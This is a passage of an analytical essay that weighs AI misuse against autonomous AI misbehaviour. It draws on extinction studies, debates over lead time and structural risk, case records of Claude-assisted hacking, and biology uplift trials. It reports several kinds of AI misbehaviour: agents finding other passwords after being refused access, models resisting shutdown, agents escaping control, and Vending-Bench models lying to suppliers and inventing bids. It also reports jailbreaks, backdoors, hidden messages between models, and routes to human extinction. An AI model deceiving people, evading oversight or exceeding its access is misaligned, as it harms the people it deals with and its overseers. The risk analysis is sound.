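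They also argue that habits alone could be dangerous. Training keeps the habits that work, and seeking power often works. For example, an agent might learn that when a program refuses it access, looking for another password usually lets it finish the task. In the wrong setting, this habit leads to a break-in, even though the agent has no plan to dominate anyone. But the harm would probably stay limited, because holding power against determined opposition takes long preparation and concealment, which are hard without planning.

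Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems which run on habits, or have closed-ended goals, may be less prone to extreme power-seeking than people often assume. If so, this affects priorities as well as the probability of a takeover, because developers could lower the risk by choosing what kind of system to build, even before anyone solves alignment.

Some critics think the argument that AI threatens human extinction offers too little to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to answer. The complaint is partly fair, since nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. But instrumental convergence does predict that weaker systems, if they can plan, will sometimes resist shutdown or oversight when this helps with an unrelated task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite experiments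 in which models appeared to do so, but warn that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 study examined whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and looked at three ways AI might cause it.

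- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if a system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The system would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
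- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable.

The study found no complete barrier to extinction on two of the three routes. However, Vermeer's team concluded that a system would need to do four things to succeed: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. The last is the difficulty that Richards and colleagues raised about electricity and chips. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

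Critics of the study think it overstated how hard the task would be. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a response to the study, one participant argues that a system that had already taken control could order one part of the population to kill another, and would have billions of years to finish. That removes much of the difficulty with isolated survivors. But the argument does not cover how the system would take control, which is the stage where RAND's requirements of persuasion and concealment apply.

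Researchers also disagree about whether a system would need extinction as an objective to cause it. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is probably right for the three routes they studied. Instrumental convergence suggests that people could also die as a side effect of a system pursuing another goal. Bengio gives the example of a system that turns most of the planet into computing equipment to do better at some other task. None of RAND's three routes resembles this, so the study neither supports nor refutes it. Such a system would need far more industrial power than one that released a pathogen, which makes the scenario more remote.

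The study matters less to the ranking than its title suggests, because H would still be enormous if people survived but permanently lost control of their future. The four requirements are more useful as a list of places to intervene, since removing any one of them would, on RAND's account, prevent extinction.

### How early the work has to start

The case for misuse first relies heavily on timing, and Russell's asteroid comparison is the usual answer to it. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. The right time to start depends on both the date of the danger and the time it takes to prepare:

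**latest safe start = date of danger − time needed for a remedy**

| Time needed | Danger in 2030 | Danger in 2040 | Danger in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2025 | 2035 | 2055 |
| 15 years | 2015 | 2025 | 2045 |
| 30 years | 2000 | 2010 | 2030 |

If a remedy for uncontrollable AI will take 15 years, someone who expects the danger in 2040 should have started in 2025, while someone who expects it in 2060 can wait until 2045. The argument for starting now therefore depends on a forecast of when the danger will arrive and an estimate of how hard the problem is, and there is even less evidence for the estimate than for the forecast.

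An earlier expected date for the danger does not always make the argument stronger. A 15-year programme would end in 2041 if it began in 2026, and in 2051 if it began ten years later. Assuming for simplicity that the programme helps only once it is complete, the delay matters only if the danger arrives between 2041 and 2051. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of that should think that waiting lowers the chance of being ready by 30 percentage points. A forecaster who is certain the danger will arrive in 2030 should think that waiting makes no difference, because the programme would finish too late either way. That forecaster needs work that produces results within four years, or some way to postpone the danger.

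In Etzioni's 2016 survey of AI researchers, Russell was among the 67.5% of respondents who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He and Dafoe objected that this did not mean the risk could wait, since by the same logic people should ignore climate change. They also pointed out that experts can badly misjudge a technology. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

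Forecasts of when AGI would arrive still differed widely in 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) rejected what it reported as a consensus in the AI industry that AGI, meaning systems that match or surpass human intelligence, would arrive by 2030 or sooner. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also quoted LeCun's 2024 view that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". It concluded that there was plenty of time and that researchers should give most of their effort to more urgent harms.

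The survey is weaker support for this conclusion than it seems. The 76% figure doesn't predict a date, because someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect the missing idea next year. Brookings' description of the technology also became outdated quickly. In July 2025 it called AI agents "glitchy" and saw no evidence that they were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that this description was no longer a safe basis for waiting, although it didn't show that agents can do AI research.

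Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning about an AI takeover of the internet described one ability, and the researchers in Etzioni's survey were estimating when superintelligence would arrive, so neither was a forecast of AGI. The formula should use the date of the first system that people cannot control, which could come before or after AGI. Anyone who subtracts 15 years from a published AGI date assumes that the two dates coincide.

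The asteroid comparison also leaves out the advantages of waiting. An asteroid's path and mass can be measured from the start, but AI researchers in 2016 had no system that resembled the ones they feared. Later researchers can experiment on systems closer to the dangerous kind, so a year of their work may achieve more. Brookings accepts that research on today's misaligned models should continue, partly because it may provide clues about more distant risks. This makes the practical disagreement smaller, since much alignment research already uses today's models.

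The lead-time argument also applies to misuse, because defences against it can take years to build. If stockpiling a vaccine takes five years and a terrorist could engineer the disease in two, the work on misuse is three years late. Lead time is a reason to put autonomous misbehaviour first only if its remedy is further behind schedule than the remedy for misuse. That is plausible if alignment needs a scientific advance and preventing misuse mostly needs more of what people already know how to do.

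### Who already works against each risk

One argument for putting autonomous misbehaviour first is that it is more neglected than misuse. Police forces, armies, intelligence agencies and computer-security firms were opposing malicious people long before AI systems became useful to criminals. A fraudster who gets hold of a better model still has to move the money through banks that look for fraud. No comparable institution has long experience of controlling a machine that might resist. In 2019 Russell complained that the world was devoting huge resources to making AI more capable, with very little thought about what would happen if that effort succeeded. Since extra research brings diminishing returns, one more researcher should achieve more on misbehaviour than on misuse.

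The strength of this argument depends on who counts as working on misuse. Most police officers do nothing about AI, and a detective who investigates burglaries adds little to the defence against AI-designed pathogens. Counting every police officer makes misuse look crowded, but it may be nearly as neglected as alignment if only specialists in AI misuse count. Counting specialists is more useful for a researcher choosing a project, though the wider institutions still matter because they reduce the harm left for specialists to prevent.

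Some of those institutions would also help against a rogue AI system. A security firm that repairs a flaw in a bank's software prevents both people and AI systems from exploiting it. Vermeer recommends better surveillance for pandemics, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on planet-heating chemicals because they would reduce the risk of extinction whatever its cause. But these measures cannot make an AI system's goals match its developer's intentions or reveal a mismatch.

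AI companies have a commercial reason to do part of that work, since customers do not want an assistant that ignores instructions. Companies will therefore tend to correct the failures their customers notice, even without help from outside researchers. They have less to gain commercially from finding a system that behaves well in every test but would act differently once it had the power to do so. If neglectedness is a reason to work on autonomous misbehaviour, it is a stronger reason to search for this kind of hidden failure than to make assistants more obedient in everyday use.

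## The case against ranking the two

Both sides of this debate assume that misuse and autonomous misbehaviour are separate enough to compare. Some researchers doubt this. They argue that misuse of an AI agent and misbehaviour by one look almost the same from outside, that some disasters fit neither description, and that many defences work whether a human or an AI starts the attack. If they are right, the ranking matters much less than both sides think.

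### The same act after a different first step

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, though he called the talk a provocation. People currently use AI systems as tools, but Ngo argues that misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to go off and do something, and that it will then behave much like an agent that took a harmful course unprompted. He says the two cases differ only in "the very first bit", and he doubts that researchers should classify dangers by that difference.

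His technical argument is that serious work against misuse ends up resembling work against misalignment. He pairs problems from each side:

| Against misuse | Against misalignment | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what users do with a model | Monitor what the model does | Much of the monitoring system is the same |
| Detect backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model | Detect deceptive alignment, where a model seems to behave well but may switch to a different policy | Certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour |
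| Prevent jailbreaks, inputs that people write to get past a model's safeguards | Prevent AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | An input leads a model to do something bad |

The pairs show that a researcher can often help with both problems at once, but the problems in a pair can still differ. Guarding the training data helps to prevent a backdoor because somebody has to plant it, whereas a model might become deceptive without anyone tampering with it. Ngo's list also leaves out conflicts between the two kinds of work. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

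Ngo thinks that, for governance, who the actor is matters more than whether the risk is classed as misuse or misalignment. Armed forces probably build most of the worst biological weapons, Ngo says, though many people treat these weapons as a misuse problem and conclude that developers should keep AI from terrorists by not releasing it openly. A state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves, so someone who fears states more than terrorists may want more open release. The actor matters for misalignment too, since a misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military uses throughout its forces.

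Ngo replaces the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would both count. Either the people or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which, and Ngo thinks most technical and governance work can go ahead without finding out. He does distinguish small coalitions from large ones, because they call for opposite policies on access.

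A focus on power grabs covers less than the categories it replaces. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal bail money isn't grabbing power, and neither is an agent that rewrites its tests. Researchers would also face a similar choice, because they would have to decide whether small groups or large ones are the greater danger.

### A fundraising agent that turns to fraud

Suppose the director of a small charity tells an agent to raise $50,000 by the end of the month. The agent invents a child who needs an operation, emails past donors about the child with a forged letter from a hospital, and collects the money.

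This could be misuse, in which the director used an AI system to cheat her donors. It could also be autonomous misbehaviour, in which she wanted honest appeals and the agent lied because lying brought in more money. The donors receive the same email and lose the same amount either way, and a bank that spots the fraud can stop the payments without knowing which description is true. Only facts about the director separate the two:

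| What she tells the agent | What she wants | Description |
|---|---|---|
| "Invent a sick child" | Fraud | Misuse |
| "Raise as much as you can" | Money, and not to know how | Disputed |
| "Raise as much as you can" | Honest appeals | Autonomous misbehaviour |

The instruction in the last two rows is identical, so even a complete record of what she typed would not settle the matter.

Cases in the middle row may be common. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave 597 people a ten-roll die task that paid one cent per point reported. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, and about 75% asked for honest reports. Another group only set the machine's goal, on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about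 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues think a vague goal makes cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without asking for it outright.

The sums were tiny, and the dial may exaggerate the problem. When participants in a later experiment wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. People usually instruct agents in words, so this later experiment is probably the better guide to the charity director's case. Even so, the experiments support Ngo's suspicion that the line between misuse and misbehaviour will often be hard to draw.

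### Disasters that fit neither description

Katja Grace argues in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) that a single disaster may need a bit of both misuse and misalignment. She sorts disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI system did, and in an accident nobody in power did. As an example of a mixed case, she imagines a businessman called Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, and his business thrives. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses thriving.

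The strange aims that win belong to the AI systems, which suggests misalignment. But this happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds to Grace like misuse. It might also have been an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to him. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. It also fits the plain definitions of the two risks poorly. Bob did not misuse the system in the plain sense, because he aimed it at profit and only accepted the harm, and "autonomous misbehaviour" leaves out his part as a buyer who saw the harm coming.

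Even if the disaster needs both Bob's choice and the system's aims, changing Bob's choice alone would achieve little, because his competitors would still buy the system. Work on structural risk starts from this kind of problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that discussions of misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on one malicious user or one careless engineer. They argue that in many situations, changing that one person's behaviour would leave the risk about as high as before. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

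To illustrate the difference, suppose 20 companies compete, and pressure to keep up gives each an independent 10% chance of taking a disastrous shortcut this year.

| Change | Chance that at least one company takes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% |
| One company becomes perfectly careful | 1 − 0.9¹⁹ = 86% |
| A rule eases the pressure, and every company's chance falls to 5% | 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% |

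Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped to start and widen the war. Historians still debate this interpretation, but if it is right, the railways did great harm while working as designed and without anyone misusing them. AI might do harm in a similar way if it weakened nuclear deterrence. If it helped states to track each other's hidden missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

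Some apparent accidents also have structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

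A dispute over terms shows that the structural view can obscure individual blame. The post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) says that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people would accept some extra risk of it for a large personal benefit. "Accident" makes such a risk sound unforeseeable, and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's four-part classification, replied in the discussion that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. That suggestion would be misleading in the Uber case, where the engineers were under pressure but still chose to turn off the brake.

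Structural risk is a good reason to add to the list of dangers, but a weaker reason to stop ranking those already on it. Someone could accept everything Zwetsloot and Dafoe say, put structural risk first, and still think misuse matters more than misbehaviour.

### Defending against specific dangers

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, would start with the harm instead of its cause. They criticise the AI safety community for treating rogue agents as inherently catastrophic, on the assumption that such agents bring an endless list of risks. They prefer to identify particular risks and defend against each. They consider cyberattack urgent, and also want investment in defences against biological threats and the dangers of military AI. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA could check its orders for dangerous sequences, which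 would hinder both a terrorist and an AI agent acting on its own.

They published this in September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control. They also admitted several errors in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI systems could improve at hacking, because they had underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of these systems to be much better at some tasks than others.

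The admission about development and testing damages their earlier position the most. They had expected people to keep control partly because hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption offers no protection from a model that its developer has not yet released.

They maintain that other parts of the essay have held up, particularly the expectation that danger will grow gradually. They argue that rogue agents became widely known while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is encouraging, but the evidence would look much the same if some agents already hid their traces well, because those agents would not appear in anyone's list of incidents.

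The approach works best for dangers that people can name in advance. Defenders can repair software and screen DNA orders, but they cannot prepare in the same way for a plan nobody has thought of, which is what many alignment researchers fear from systems more capable than people. The approach also depends more than it seems to on whether the harm comes from human misuse or from an AI acting on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan single out cyberattack because agents can carry it out autonomously. Their main proposals to prevent further incidents concern control, the security measures that keep a company's own agents within bounds. They say better control would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. However, it does little to stop a criminal who runs an open model at home.

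### What the cause still decides

The charity's donors may not care whether the director or the agent thought of lying to them, but a court would. The director is guilty of fraud if she asked for it, but may at most have been careless if she wanted honest appeals. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses agents that exceed their implied authority, the unstated permission that comes with a task. An agent told to raise money presumably has implied authority to write to donors but not to forge a letter. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Under such a rule, the donors might be compensated without an inquiry into the director's intentions, but prosecutors would still have to decide whether to charge her.

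The cause also determines the remedy. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 customers who each give its agent three fundraising tasks a year, and it discovers 30 frauds. If ten dishonest customers ordered all 30, removing those ten ends the problem. If the agent turns to fraud unprompted in one task out of every 1,000, the frauds will probably involve about 30 different customers. Removing them would punish innocent people and leave 9,970 customers, with an expected 29.9 frauds the next year. The company would need to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

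Before removing or warning anyone, the company has to know whose agent sent the emails. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that victims see only the agent's actions, while the company hosting the model holds the records that link those actions to an account. This is true of both kinds of harm, which supports Ngo. But the owner's intent changes how investigators have to search. If the owner has nothing to hide, investigators can send the agent a message containing an unusual code and look for that code in the host's records. A criminal can have incoming messages rewritten before the model reads them, which could remove the code.

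Finally, knowing the cause of a harm helps to predict whether it will happen again. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which AI agents manage a vending-machine business and try to make as much money as possible. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), the company reported that three earlier Claude models had used deception to win. It found no deception in Claude Opus 4.8, though that model still joined in some price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with the next model it describes, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Claude Opus 5 inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, while reaching a record average balance of $11,182.

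These were simulations, so no real customer lost money. The aim in every simulation was to make money, but the amount of deception changed with the model, so the aim alone cannot explain it. A new version of the charity's agent could therefore bring back a fault that an earlier version had lost, even if every director was honest. The results also count against the prediction in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent with a harmless objective is increasingly unlikely to find and carry out an overtly harmful plan.

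### Projects still compete for money

Nobody has to call misuse or misbehaviour the greater risk in order to choose between research projects. A funder can add up what each project does about both:

**value of a project = (expected harm from misuse × share removed) + (expected harm from misbehaviour × share removed)**

In the invented figures used earlier, the expected harm is 100,000 deaths from misuse and 200,000 from misbehaviour. Suppose each team-year of work on a shared defence, such as better monitoring of agents, reduces both risks by one part in 20,000.

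| One team-year spent on | Misuse deaths prevented | Misbehaviour deaths prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Misbehaviour only, case A (hard to reduce) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Misbehaviour only, case B (easier to reduce) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Shared defence | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The shared defence is the best choice in case A, although it does less about misuse than a specialised project would. In case B, specialised work on misbehaviour is better. Overlap is therefore an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a shared project should come first. The funder also needs a separate estimate for each risk to fill in the table, so the two categories are still useful to someone who refuses to rank them.

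Kapoor and Narayanan make such a choice themselves. They expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment, partly because AI companies have neglected existing control techniques. The forecasting group AI Futures Project had already disputed the idea behind this choice, that control without alignment is enough, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay.

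## What people have done with AI, and how much it added

A funder comparing projects needs an estimate of the expected harm from misuse, and can start with the growing record of cases. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have described how spies, extortionists, fraudsters and propagandists used commercial models. Some of these accounts show how much of the work the AI system did. The harm it added is harder to measure, because investigators cannot see what the same people would have done without it.

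### Espionage and data theft

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, and decided what data to keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

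Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The evidence for this campaign comes only from Anthropic, which made the tool. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. The account may still be accurate, but nobody outside the company has been able to verify its estimate of 80 to 90%.

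A breach of Mexican government agencies a few months later left much more evidence, because researchers recovered records from servers the attacker controlled. Check Point Research describes a single operator who broke into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands, about five for each prompt. In some later sessions the model also took steps the operator had not requested. This fits Ngo's point that a misused agent can behave much like one that misbehaves unprompted, although here a person had clearly directed it towards the harm.

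Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that discovered the breach, counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the number of records cannot be the number of victims. It is unclear whether the attacker used the data.

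Some of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Gambit says the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, but OpenAI says its tools refused to help. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published, so it had a commercial reason to make the breach sound serious. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards, which leaves little doubt that the misuse took place.

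A large number of victims does not mean that AI did most of the work. Check Point Research also describes a criminal platform with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, whose operator used Claude mainly to understand and repair the platform's software and to sort the results. Claims Journal, citing researchers at Amazon, reports that a small group used widely available AI tools to help it break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries.

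Every operation in Check Point Research's digest was discovered because the attacker made a mistake or an AI provider was monitoring its users, not because a victim's defences detected it. The known cases therefore over-represent careless criminals and users of closely monitored models. A careful criminal running an open-weight model at home would probably not appear among them. These cases give a minimum for the amount of misuse, but they may be a poor guide to undetected cases.

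### A wider range of attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of the hacking cases, with Anthropic's own figures.

| Actor | Organisations affected | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Spies whom Anthropic links to the Russian state | More than 20 targeted; email taken from at least eight | Automated much of the operation, while people decided whom to target |
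| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About 200, through one software supplier | Nearly all of the work |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targeted; at least three lost data or control of systems | Searched for software flaws around the clock, while people joined in for the break-ins |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targeted; at least 14 entered | Ran a team of agents and helped to build a tool for exposing political opponents |

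All of these operations relied on techniques that defenders had seen before. Anthropic argues that AI has instead reduced the resources an operation needs, so a lone activist can now run a campaign that once required a team. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

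Some of the more ambitious attempts failed. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have gone wrong, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

Anthropic points out that these cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are weak evidence of how well an average criminal does with AI. A broader measure is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. But the number of bans also depends on how hard the company looks, so a rise could mean better detection instead of more crime.

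How much the AI did is also a poor basis for ranking the cases. Anthropic found that people had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Greater autonomy lets an attacker work faster and on more targets, but the damage also depends on who the targets are and what the attacker takes.

### Fraud, propaganda and sexual deepfakes

The clearest fraud figures in Anthropic's September cases are about a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. Users paid to keep the conversations going. The studio hired real people to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

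Anthropic does not say how much users lost, and one studio cannot show how much fraud AI causes in total. But it does show how easily this kind of fraud can grow, because the studio removed the limit on how many conversations a human swindler can hold in a day.

A fraudster does not need to know anything about AI either. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a service that sells a ready-made system for defrauding businesses by email. The sellers have already chosen the models and dealt with the safeguards. After another security company exposed the service, its operators kept it online and added AI features faster.

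Propagandists have had less success finding an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to help run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. AI made the articles easier to produce, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers. The operations with the widest real reach were those that state media carried, such as a Russian-run campaign broadcast on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

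Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people, harm their victims more directly. A fraudster needs someone to believe a lie and send money, but a sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. AI also replaces most of the skill once needed to make a convincing forgery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found robust evidence of harm, but counts of victims are likely to be too low because some people never learn that the images exist and others do not want to report them. Anthropic's cases would include very few of these images, since people use Claude for text and code. Even the dating-app studio used another company's model to make its pictures.

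### Why uplift needs a control group

In its September cases, Anthropic judges how much AI added by looking at the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Investigators can see what attackers achieved with AI but have to guess what the same attackers would have achieved without it.

The share of work that AI does cannot fill the gap. Suppose that the hackers' time is the only thing limiting how many operations they run. Then

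**operations the same team can run = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people**

If AI does 80% of a hacking team's work, the team can run five times as many operations, and if it does 90%, ten times as many. These are upper limits for the group GTG-1002, because its members also had to check for results that Claude had invented. A government that already employs thousands of hackers may gain little except lower costs, because it could have carried out the same attacks anyway. If an attacker could not have broken in without AI, the AI may account for all of the harm, even if it did only half of the work.

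To measure uplift, researchers need a control group of similar people who attempt the same task without AI. They can't tell how much the AI helped from the success rate of the people who used it alone. Suppose 30 out of 100 people with an AI system complete a task. If 28 out of 100 people with only a search engine complete it, the AI made little difference. If only three do, the AI made people ten times as likely to succeed.

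The researchers should also assign people to the groups at random. If participants could choose, the most skilled or determined might all pick the AI, and their success would make it look more useful than it was. Court cases and threat reports can't provide this comparison, and nobody would want to wait for enough real biological attacks to attempt one.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of biological uplift, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google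 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

The trial had so few successes that chance could have hidden a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues give a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the control group's success rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to success rates with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The results are therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

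A trial roughly four times as large could settle the matter. By a standard approximation, it would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI rarely got to the end, but they tended to get further than the control group, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks.

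Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may give no benefit, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This is the most informative estimate in the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

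Even modest uplift from AI could matter when the possible harm is very large. Suppose, for illustration, that biological attacks without AI would kill an expected 100,000 people, and that this number rises in proportion to the success rate at a typical laboratory task.

| Uplift per task | Expected deaths with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end of the interval) | 74,000 | −26,000 |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 142,000 | +42,000 |
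| 2.62 (upper end) | 262,000 | +162,000 |

People who want to put misuse first can cite the bottom row, and sceptics can cite the top one. The trial doesn't settle which side is right, but it makes a tenfold increase unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. This matters because some warnings about AI and biological weapons assume that a chatbot can give almost anyone a virologist's skills.

The trial also differs from a real attack. Terrorists might work as a group, spend years on it or recruit someone with training, but the trial's participants had a well-equipped laboratory and did not have to hide from the police. The largest difference is that the trial used older models. AI improved a great deal between mid-2025 and late 2026, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to learn whether the result still holds.

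### A larger effect on a computer

AI helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat the experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

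The two studies used models from about the same time, so better AI probably does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that an AI system can often answer a test question by itself. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. In a laboratory, a person still has to notice that a sample looks contaminated and learn to handle it properly. Hong and colleagues' participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to watch someone do the work. Models also gave them wrong information about materials for one of the harder tasks.

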